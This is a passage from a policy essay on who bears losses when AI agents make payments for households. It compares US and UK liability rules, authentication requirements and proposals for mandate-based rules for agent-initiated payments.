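An American household could be worse off. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits customers' liability for many kinds of unauthorised payment, but the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, expects that agents may expose further gaps in the Act. Under the regulation that implements it, a customer who gives another person her card or password is generally liable for what that person does with it, even beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised.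 Because software is not a person, it is unclear whether courts would apply this rule to an agent. If they did, the household could bear the whole loss on Thursday.

Shops face uncertainty too. McDougall's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that 58% of British online merchants surveyed believed agents had already bought from them, while 41% were very confident in the liability rules. Even 41% seems high, since lawyers regard so many of these questions as open.

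### Existing law or new rules?

There is a good case for relying mainly on existing law. British financial regulation mostly applies to activities, whatever technology a firm uses, so a company that provides payment services through an agent may need authorisation just as it would for an app. The refund rules already give banks a reason to enforce mandates. Mills recommends adapting these rules instead of creating a new regime. GoCardless' *AI Adoption Plan* makes the same recommendation, although GoCardless, as a payments company, has an obvious interest in avoiding a new regime.

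New rules could also come too early. Lawyers and other participants at an August meeting found no agreed definition of an agent, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026). A broad definition might cover both a program that renews a magazine subscription and one that trades millions of euros. The FCA's chief executive argued in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) that AI is developing faster than traditional regulation can.

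Industry might fill some of the gaps. The Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards (CFES) and Meta propose in CFES's *Agentic Payments* that companies apply the common law on principals and agents to AI. That law has long dealt with employees who exceed their instructions. But a household would not have meaningfully agreed to an industry framework, and Meta makes one of the agents whose mistakes the framework would cover.

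The case for new rules is strongest where existing ones assume that a person approves each payment. Strong customer authentication may require a fingerprint, which an agent cannot provide. Pinsent Masons points out that existing exemptions offer only limited alternatives, and suggests a token that the customer approves once and the agent can then use for a limited time and purpose. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said it is probably unrealistic to rely on a human to check everything agents do.

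Uncertainty about who bears losses could also make tiers pointless. Mills argues that a firm that can't tell who would pay for a third-party agent's mistake will sensibly ask the customer to confirm every step. The household could then hold a valid £150 mandate and still have to approve every grocery purchase. Freshfields notes that 67% of consumers in research for the review were highly concerned about a lack of protection if AI in finance went wrong.

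Pinsent Masons suggests splitting authorisation into two stages. The first would establish whether the household gave the agent authority, and on what terms. The second would establish whether each payment kept to those terms. If a payment did not, the company that deployed the agent might take some responsibility. This would give a clear answer for the £400 transfer, but not for the onions or the £55 fraud, because both were within the limit.

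A few specific rules would probably work better than an entirely new regime or no change. Whoever agrees to enforce a limit should refund payments above it, which would give banks and wallet providers a reason to check carefully. Fraud reimbursement should cover deceived agents on the same terms as deceived customers. The household should normally pay for a poor purchase within its limit, as it would if it had sent a careless friend to the shop, unless the supplier had promised better or failed to fix a fault it knew about. Regulators could adopt these rules before agreeing on a registry or a common credential, because each rule depends on the mandate, not on a standard definition of an agent.
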